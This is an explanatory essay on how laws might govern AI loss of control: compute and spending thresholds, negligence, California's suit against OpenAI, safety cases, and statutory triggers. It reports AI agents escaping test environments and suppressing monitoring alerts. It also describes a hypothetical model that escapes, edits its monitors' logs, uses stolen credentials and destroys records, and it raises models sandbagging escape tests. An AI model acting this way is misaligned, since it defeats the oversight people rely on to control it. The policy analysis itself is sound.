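In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

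Outsiders' estimates of training compute could be far off. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, had earlier guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. After the disclosure he considered a figure four times lower, which would put them below the American threshold instead of well above it. A developer can easily count compute from its own records, but a regulator without those records has to infer it from chips, prices and guesses about efficiency.

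The effect on California's law depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to a particular model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above 10<sup>26</sup>. Kaplan's "most" allows exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may be among them. Even if he is right, Anthropic is still covered and must publish a safety framework.

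However, the duty to publish a report before release applies to each new frontier model. Anthropic would have no such duty under SB 53 for a Claude model below the compute threshold, no matter how capable the model was. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but another company could choose not to. A rival that matched Claude's capabilities while keeping every model below 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not be a frontier developer, even with billions of dollars in revenue.

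How a statute counts compute can change whether it covers a model. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* notes that California adds the compute from later fine-tuning to that of the original training. The statute also counts reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on a base model and then improves it in three rounds of 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> each. The total is 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the last version is a frontier model even though every individual stage was well below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

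Anthropic's figure does include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification on social media that backslashN relays. It is less clear whether the figure includes every earlier stage of a model's history, or how California would treat distillation, since a small model that learns from a large model's answers is not obviously a modification of the large one. The EU AI Act is broader, because one of its recitals, which guide interpretation, includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

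Most of these Claude models are probably still above the European line, which is a tenth of the American one. But backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup>, without giving exact totals. The former American export control on model weights also used 10<sup>26</sup>, so even if it had survived, it would have let Anthropic export most of this year's models without a license.

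The disclosure also bears on a dispute in Washington. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would classify models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that leading models use roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). For most of this year's Claude models, the actual gap is less than tenfold. Sacks's other concern, that the bill would burden smaller developers, is stronger. A run at the threshold costs $14 million, and will cost less as chips improve, so many startups could cross it without building anything close to the frontier.

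### Regulating the developer instead

Regulators could avoid recounting operations every year by regulating companies according to their size or spending. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose rules that apply based on features of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it secures its models and uses them internally. A developer can't escape such a rule by training more efficiently or distilling a large model into a small one.

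Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. New York originally used similar spending figures to define large developers, but Cooley reports that the amended act uses annual revenue above $500 million, as California does. New York and California apply the revenue test only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold.

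The table shows how different triggers would treat four invented developers.

| Developer | California's SB 53 | EU compute line | A trigger of $1 billion a year in AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns and spends billions; best model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| No revenue, spends $2 billion; best model took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Lighter duties | Covered | Covered |
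| Carmaker that spends $2 billion on driving software | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Spends $30 million distilling another company's model, using 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A spending trigger best covers the companies most likely to build something new and dangerous, and it applies to their internal work. It also covers the carmaker, unless the law limits it to general-purpose AI. No trigger in the table covers the small distiller, yet its model may be the one a criminal ends up using, especially if it publishes the weights. Regulating developers by size therefore protects better against loss of control than against misuse, because preventing misuse also requires some way to regulate cheap copies.

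Any cut-off gives a company a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes critics' worry about this "regulatory cliff". A company can hold its training to 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and lose very little capability, but it will be much less willing to hold down its revenue or research budget. Lawmakers could make avoidance harder by covering a developer that crosses *either* a compute or a spending threshold, instead of requiring both as SB 1047 did with compute and cost.

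### What the count triggers

Once a model or company crosses a threshold, someone has to decide which risks to look for. Under the 2023 order, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other things. In Europe, developers assess the risks listed in the code of practice and decide what level of each is acceptable. California's SB 53 leaves still more to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as relying on developers to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments.

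Training-compute thresholds postpone the problem that misuse is easier to measure than misalignment until models are tested. Developers can count successes in a simulated network attack, but they still have no agreed scale for deception. More testing, such as the independent checks throughout training and deployment in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would improve the evidence about misalignment but would not establish a cut-off for it.

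Some duties don't depend on a test result, though. A legislature could require every developer above a compute or spending threshold to protect its weights, monitor its agents' internal work and report incidents. These duties would apply whether a model was honest, deceptive or impossible to judge. A rough estimate of compute or spending may be enough to apply them, as long as the threshold is low enough to include the models that matter.

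Companies are also considering a measure other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss even if compute stays the same, so this measure would catch some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss whatever that later stage adds. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. The company could use loss to decide when to stop, but it would still need a way to judge whether its monitoring was good enough to continue.

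## Can law govern a risk that has no measurable threshold?

A court can decide that a builder guarded a trench badly without knowing the probability that a passer-by would fall in. Lawmakers could treat misalignment the same way, by regulating a developer's precautions without measuring the model's disposition. A duty of care requires precautions that are reasonable given the dangers the developer could foresee. A process rule requires named steps, such as assessing a risk, publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents and giving auditors access.

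### SB 1047 and reasonable care

California nearly enacted a duty of care for frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill started out closer to a capability threshold. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, describes a "positive safety determination" that would have freed a developer from most of the bill's duties. A developer could make one if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability.

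A later version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, which under the bill's definition did not mean full or practical certainty. Critics still claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* suggests that this misreading helped get the phrase removed. The final version required "reasonable care", the standard negligence law already applies to drivers and landlords.

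California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both chambers, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. They would also have had to write a safety protocol and take reasonable care to prevent "unreasonable risks" of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, so the duty covered misalignment as well as weapons. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and from 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

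To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A judge could have used that comparison without a scale for measuring deception.

Wiener defended the bill in public with examples of misuse. He told KQED that the question was whether to let AI models make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

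California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also objected that the bill's compute and cost trigger, which covered only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security. Neither objection was to reasonable care as a standard, so the veto is poor evidence that a duty of care cannot work. However, his demand for empirical grounding would have been harder to meet for misalignment than for cyberattacks.

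Newsom later returned to some of the bill's ideas. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several test environments, Newsom asked state agencies how to require a shutdown switch, outside evaluators and independent verification of safety frameworks. He wanted their recommendations by November 16.

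### California's suit against OpenAI

The same day, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The suit relies on two general laws that long predate frontier AI and does not claim negligence. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

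The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Attorney General Bonta also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it kept its tests contained and monitored. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

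None of these claims requires a court to measure how misaligned the models were. The complaint calls talk of "rogue" AI science fiction and alleges that OpenAI supervised a dangerous activity badly. The deception claim depends even less on the models, since a judge can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with the monitoring it had.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint uses some of OpenAI's other disclosures against the company, including one that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer, unless the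 law requires them to publish.

Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants (the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company), the penalty would be only $400,000. When the violation is deception, courts can instead count each misleading communication. The trial judge did so in *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh, and a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022.

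The nuisance claim has a useful precedent in *People v. ConAgra* (2017). A California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they had to pay toward removing it. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply public nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids.

The case has barely begun. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, describes only Bonta's accusations, and nobody had reported a ruling by early December.

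### Foreseeability, breach and causation

A negligence claim would require the state or a victim to prove more. In a suit over a misaligned agent, they would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the developer breached its duty of care, and that the breach caused the harm. Florida made a negligence claim in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI over harm connected with ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

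Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, so harm from an AI system may be legally foreseeable even if nobody could predict what the system would do without instructions. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh, and an eight-year-old boy knocked one in. The lamp exploded and burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them.

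California similarly argues in its complaint that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. On this view, a model's unpredictability makes harm more foreseeable. The argument is weaker for a model that behaved well in every test and then did something no AI system had done before. Once an incident is public, though, every developer has reason to expect another of the same kind.

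The best-known test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

If isolating a test costs $1 million and would prevent a break-in that would cost its victims $50 million, the developer should isolate the test whenever the chance of a break-in is above 2%. A court would only have to decide whether the chance was above 2%, which is easy if agents had been escaping for weeks. The court would find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have delayed a model for a year to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, because the delay would be enormously expensive and estimates of the catastrophe's probability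 differ by factors of thousands.

Most juries never do this calculation. They consider whether the defendant followed its own policies and what other companies do. But an industry can't set its own legal standard by being uniformly careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

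To prove causation, a victim must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. This may be easier in AI cases than in most others, because a developer can run the same model again with different safeguards, while nobody can replay a car crash with a more careful driver. OpenAI's tests of its public safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in could serve as such evidence. A developer might also argue that the agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. That argument should fail when the agent did what the precaution was meant to prevent.

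Identifying the agent could be harder, because several companies' models may be active on a network at once. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions could be traced to it.

Some victims could prove all of this and still recover nothing. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not sue in negligence for purely financial losses after a gas leak drove away their customers. A company that lost business because an AI agent disabled someone else's network might face the same obstacle.

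### Acting before the harm

Negligence suits generally come after an injury, which is too late if an AI system has irreversibly escaped human control. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because no company can pay out more than it owns.

Other kinds of lawsuit can start earlier. Under nuisance law, a judge can order a company to end a dangerous condition before it causes further harm, which is what Bonta is asking for. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for imminent threats to public safety as well as for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

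In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits try to go further by asking for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under one of the laws that Bonta used. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under that law have had to show that they lost money or property themselves. This requirement, which does not apply to the attorney general, could end the case before a judge considers how dangerous the models are.

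Even a suit of this kind usually succeeds only with some evidence that the danger is real, whereas a process rule can apply to a developer that has never had an incident.

### Duties to assess, publish and report

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, mainly sets process rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists requirements for published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight. The company can meet this duty without knowing how likely its model is to try.

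New York's RAISE Act also originally contained a substantive limit, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed it when they rewrote the act to resemble SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories with the most capable models must assess loss of control as one of four named risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a model's tendencies, such as seeking power or disregarding the law.

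| Duty | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for managing risk | Published | Published | Sent to the European Commission |
| Report on a new model | Published before release | Published before release | Sent to the Commission before release |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
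| Outside evaluators | Company discloses whether it used them | Company discloses whether it used them | Generally required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The code still uses thresholds. For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers and explain what level of risk it will accept. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. This requirement is probably one reason OpenAI's framework has tiers for loss of control, even though the company calls most of them exploratory. A process rule can therefore push companies to start developing the measure that lawmakers lack.

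Companies still choose the tiers, which draws the complaint that they are judging their own work. SB 53 leaves them even more freedom. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law's aim as greater transparency in how developers define and assess their thresholds, and the law does not set a minimum. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

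Publication puts some pressure on a company, because customers, journalists and rivals can see what it has changed. It also creates legal risk, since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. But the law does not penalize a company for promising little if it keeps its promise. In Europe, the Commission can challenge a weak assessment directly, because the AI Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the code only helps them show that they have done so.

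Incident reporting has a different gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, although some deception of the developer can also count. A break-in that only exposes data might not qualify. In his September order, Newsom asked for ways to widen the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Kuang.

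### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company has to argue from evidence that its system is safe enough, rather than just complete a list of steps. The company states a main claim, such as "this agent cannot seriously harm outsiders during testing", and divides it into smaller claims about how well the test is isolated, how it is monitored and how quickly staff can stop the agent. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which part of the argument is weakest.

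British nuclear regulators have used safety cases for decades. A reactor's operator has to argue that it is safe, and inspectors can refuse permission to start it if they don't accept the argument. Nuclear safety cases contain many numbers, including the failure rates of pumps and valves. But inspectors also had to deal with a component whose reliability nobody could measure well, so the approach may still be useful for AI.

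The Sizewell B reactor, which opened in 1995, used software to shut it down in an emergency. By the formula for clean trials, showing that such software fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Inspectors instead required the operator to show that the software's makers had worked to a very high standard, and required independent specialists to examine and test the finished product. The reactor also had a second shutdown system that did not use software, so its safety did not depend entirely on the software.

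A safety case for AI can use a similar backup. Instead of arguing that a model is aligned, the developer assumes that it is misaligned and argues that the safeguards would hold anyway. In the formula for the chance of loss of control, this means setting both the chance that a capable enough system exists and the chance that it is misaligned to 100%:

chance of loss of control ≤ 1 × 1 × chance that safeguards fail

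Testers can estimate this last probability by playing the part of a misaligned model. If they try to escape 300 times and never succeed, they can say with 95% confidence that similar attempts would succeed less than 1% of the time.

The estimate holds only if the real model is no better at escaping than the testers, which becomes less likely as models improve. Developers can use the model itself as the attacker, but a misaligned model might deliberately underperform in the test. The method is therefore most convincing for models of moderate ability and for settings where the model has few permissions to exploit.

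Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been finished the year before. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, largely because its writers assumed that a plane with a 30-year record was safe and set out to confirm it. An AI developer whose earlier models caused no disaster could easily make the same mistake about its next one.

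One remedy is to give the reviewer a reason to look for faults and the power to act on them. Nuclear inspectors can keep a reactor closed, but no American frontier AI law lets an official withhold approval from a model because its safety argument is weak.

### Auditors without a yardstick

Private auditors could supply some of the scrutiny that governments lack the staff to provide. California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed creating a market for them. Under an early version, the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. Each organization would have followed its own approved plan for deciding whether a developer had reduced the risks enough. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

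One objection to independent verification is that an auditor can't certify what nobody can measure. Accountants check a company's books against detailed standards, but no such standards exist for a model's honesty. Supporters reply that competing organizations could develop them faster than a legislature could, and improve them as the science improves.

In the meantime, auditors can also check whether monitoring covers every internal run, whether staff answer alerts in time, and whether a company has disclosed all the incidents in its records. Outsiders can go further and judge a company's argument without a scale of misalignment. METR did this when it agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but rejected much of the reasoning for it, a distinction that a pass-or-fail certificate would not have shown.

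Independence is harder to secure, because developers would choose and pay the organizations that certified them. Banks similarly paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. SB 813 would have let the attorney general withdraw an organization's designation if it lost its independence from the industry, but officials would have had to detect that loss first.

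The proposed defense against lawsuits would also have weakened the duty of care. If an auditor certified a model as safe and the model later attacked a hospital's network, the developer could have used the certificate to defeat the hospital's claim, even though the auditor had no reliable way to detect the disposition that caused the attack. A safer rule would limit certificates to facts that auditors can check, such as whether the developer tested its monitoring, and let courts decide whether those precautions were enough.

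## What happens when lawmakers try to write a trigger for loss of control?

Lawmakers need a trigger that defines when an official may stop a model, because an auditor's certificate does not settle that. Since 2023, several American texts have included loss of control in such a trigger. Some describe what a model can do, some set a figure for the harm it might cause, and others list ways it might misbehave.

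### What the model can do

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined a class of "dual-use" models by their high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. One of its examples was a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

This wording describes a capability, so a developer could find evidence of it before release. A model that hid its work from monitors when testers told it to try would arguably qualify, regardless of what it would do unprompted. But the wording doesn't make clear who must be evading human oversight, so it could also cover a model that helps a trader hide losses from a bank's compliance staff.

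The order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, and set a training compute threshold to use until it did. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024, again based on compute, but never finished it. In practice, developers only had to count training operations, so nobody had to apply the clause by deciding whether a model could evade control. Developers over the threshold only had to report to the government.

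### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53 starts from the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something on a short list:

- give "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
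- act with "no meaningful human oversight" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The figures are political choices. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used $500 million in damage. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. Lawmakers later rewrote it to match California's threshold of 50, though nobody had measured anything that made 50 a better number than 100.

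The figures still help exclude minor incidents. A model that ignores a stop command for two seconds has briefly evaded control, but it is unlikely to kill 50 people by doing so. SB 53 also partly avoids the question of whose intentions count, because evading the control of either the developer or the user is enough. If a user tells a model to escape its developer and it obeys, the clause covers it.

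The clause about crimes gets around the lack of a human perpetrator, but it brings back the problem of judging intent, which outcome figures were supposed to avoid. Murder and theft depend on what the person intended. Someone who moves a company's money to the wrong account might be a thief or might have misread an invoice. If an AI agent did the same, a court applying the clause would have to decide which of those people to compare it to, and so make some judgment about what the model was trying to do.

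Two other phrases could matter a great deal in a real case. The $1 billion has to be damage to property or loss of it, so a court might not count lost sales, which made up much of the cost of NotPetya. The damage also has to come from a single incident. If copies of an escaped model did $100 million of damage at each of 40 companies over a year, the total would be $4 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 40 separate incidents.

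Because SB 53 defines a risk, a developer could in principle find one before anyone is hurt. But the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", and the developer makes the first judgment in its own safety framework.

### Loss of control without a body count

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, borrows most of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Under California's SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, but the federal bill counts "loss of control" of a model with no further condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, notes that three of the bill's four types of incident require no harm.

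The bill does not define loss of control, however. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Most people would call that a loss of control, but the stricter definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* might exclude it. A developer deciding whether to file a report would have to guess which meaning a court would use.

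Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreement, even between the *International AI Safety Report* and the EU's code of practice. They warn that vague wording could lead officials to raise false alarms over minor events. They propose grading events by severity and by how hard they are to contain. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and a "strict" one ends in human extinction.

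The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a deviation. A statute could use these grades by requiring a report for a deviation and a halt at signs of something worse. The top grade would not work as a trigger, because by then nobody could enforce either duty.

The FRONTIER Act also sets a limit on acceptable risk, which SB 53 does not. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards achieved this. On a simple reading, a model that brings $50 billion in benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion disaster would pass as long as the annual chance of the disaster was below 5%. That limit is far higher than the one-in-10,000 risk of death that British regulators treat as unacceptable for a nuclear plant.

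### Lists of traits

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal took another approach in their AI Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Their definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, lists seven alternatives joined by "or". A system meets the definition if, for example, it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", operates "beyond the scope intended" or subverts a shutdown mechanism. Only the last alternative, unpredictable behavior, has to be harmful to humanity.

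Evidence that this trigger has been met is easy to find, because a log showing one broken rule would be enough. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. That error would count as a loss of control under a literal reading of the Senate definition.

The definition's breadth does little damage in this bill, because no duty depends on a finding that a system meets it. FedScoop reports that the bill would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy, and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers would have to take part before a model entered commerce. Training compute determines which developers have to take part, and the threshold is again 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The department would estimate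 how likely loss of control was, but the bill sets no score that a model must reach. A long list is a reasonable guide for researchers deciding what to look for in these tests.

A loss-of-control trigger is much riskier in a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The article objects that existing products already have some of these traits.

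The bill's supporters have a reason to start with precursors, because a ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. But an earlier trigger will cover a larger number of harmless systems, and a ban gives their developers no way to show that the systems are harmless.

### Anthropic's draft and the meaning of "imminent"

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved the same figures as California's law. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The power would cover a model's use as well as its release,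 according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case. No other agency could suspend the model. One argument for requiring a court order is that a court can stop an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons. Similarly, since 1972 the Consumer Product Safety Commission has been able to ask a federal court to act against a product that poses an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death or severe injury.

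Much depends on how a court would read "imminent". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, the Supreme Court held that a danger is imminent under a federal waste law only if it threatens to occur immediately, although its effects may come later. On that reading, Commerce might succeed against a model that was running on a company's network and had already tried to escape. It would have more trouble with an unreleased model that had only done badly in tests.

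Stanciuc reports that Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it would make a model much harder to block and set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

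Anthropic promised a revision within days to the wording on which state laws the bill would override, which it told lawmakers was "not precise enough". That change does not address the complaint about blocking a model, which concerns the imminence requirement and the need to go to court.

### One model under three triggers

Suppose a developer covered by all these texts trains a new programming model. In March, testers tell it to break out of a sealed environment, and it succeeds. In May, it breaks out during an ordinary job without being told to. It edits the logs its monitors read and uses stolen credentials to rent $40,000 of computing power. Staff stop it after two days. In July, a copy they missed erases business records worth $1.2 billion.

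| Trigger | March: escapes when told to | May: escapes unasked | July: destroys the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Perhaps, if a billion-dollar loss is foreseeable | More likely | Yes |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, loss of control | No, since it followed instructions | Yes, on several traits | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft, power to block | Probably not | Only if a court finds that a far larger loss is imminent | Only if another loss on that scale is imminent |

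May is the best time to act because the model has shown that it can escape and sometimes does so unprompted, but the damage is still small. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition gives the clearest answer in May, but it would give the same answer for Air Canada's chatbot. Under SB 53, the answer depends on a forecast. The developer could say that a $40,000 theft does not make a billion-dollar loss foreseeable, and before July that would be hard to disprove.

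Anthropic's draft is oddly unhelpful even in July, because its test is forward-looking. The destroyed records would be strong evidence that the model was dangerous, but Commerce would still have to show that something similar was about to happen again. If Commerce won, the order would bind the developer but would not affect the missing copy.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act share a clause that nearly covers the events of May. It defines an incident to include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior. The edited logs seem to fit. However, the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which again requires a forecast, and the clause only requires a report to the government. A stronger trigger could drop that condition and require the developer to suspend the model whenever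 it both leaves its permitted environment and hides having done so. Investigators could check both from records, without having to infer the model's goals.

### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short unsigned proposal published in November, would have the government define several levels of danger instead of a single threshold. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The national laboratories, the standards institute NIST, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would check the safeguards while a model was still in development, so a company's duties could begin well before any harm.

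The proposal has two models that work differently. One is the Department of Energy's system for grading nuclear facilities, which is based mostly on how much radioactive material they hold. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in category 3 and 900 grams put it in category 2. Nobody can measure an AI system's disposition to escape the way inspectors can weigh plutonium.

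Biosafety levels are a better match. Experts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) consider how easily a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists, then recommend one of four levels of laboratory precautions. They don't reduce the danger to a single number, and they can act before they have much evidence. In early 2020, when scientists still did not know how deadly the new coronavirus was, the CDC told laboratories to grow it only under level 3 precautions, the second strictest.

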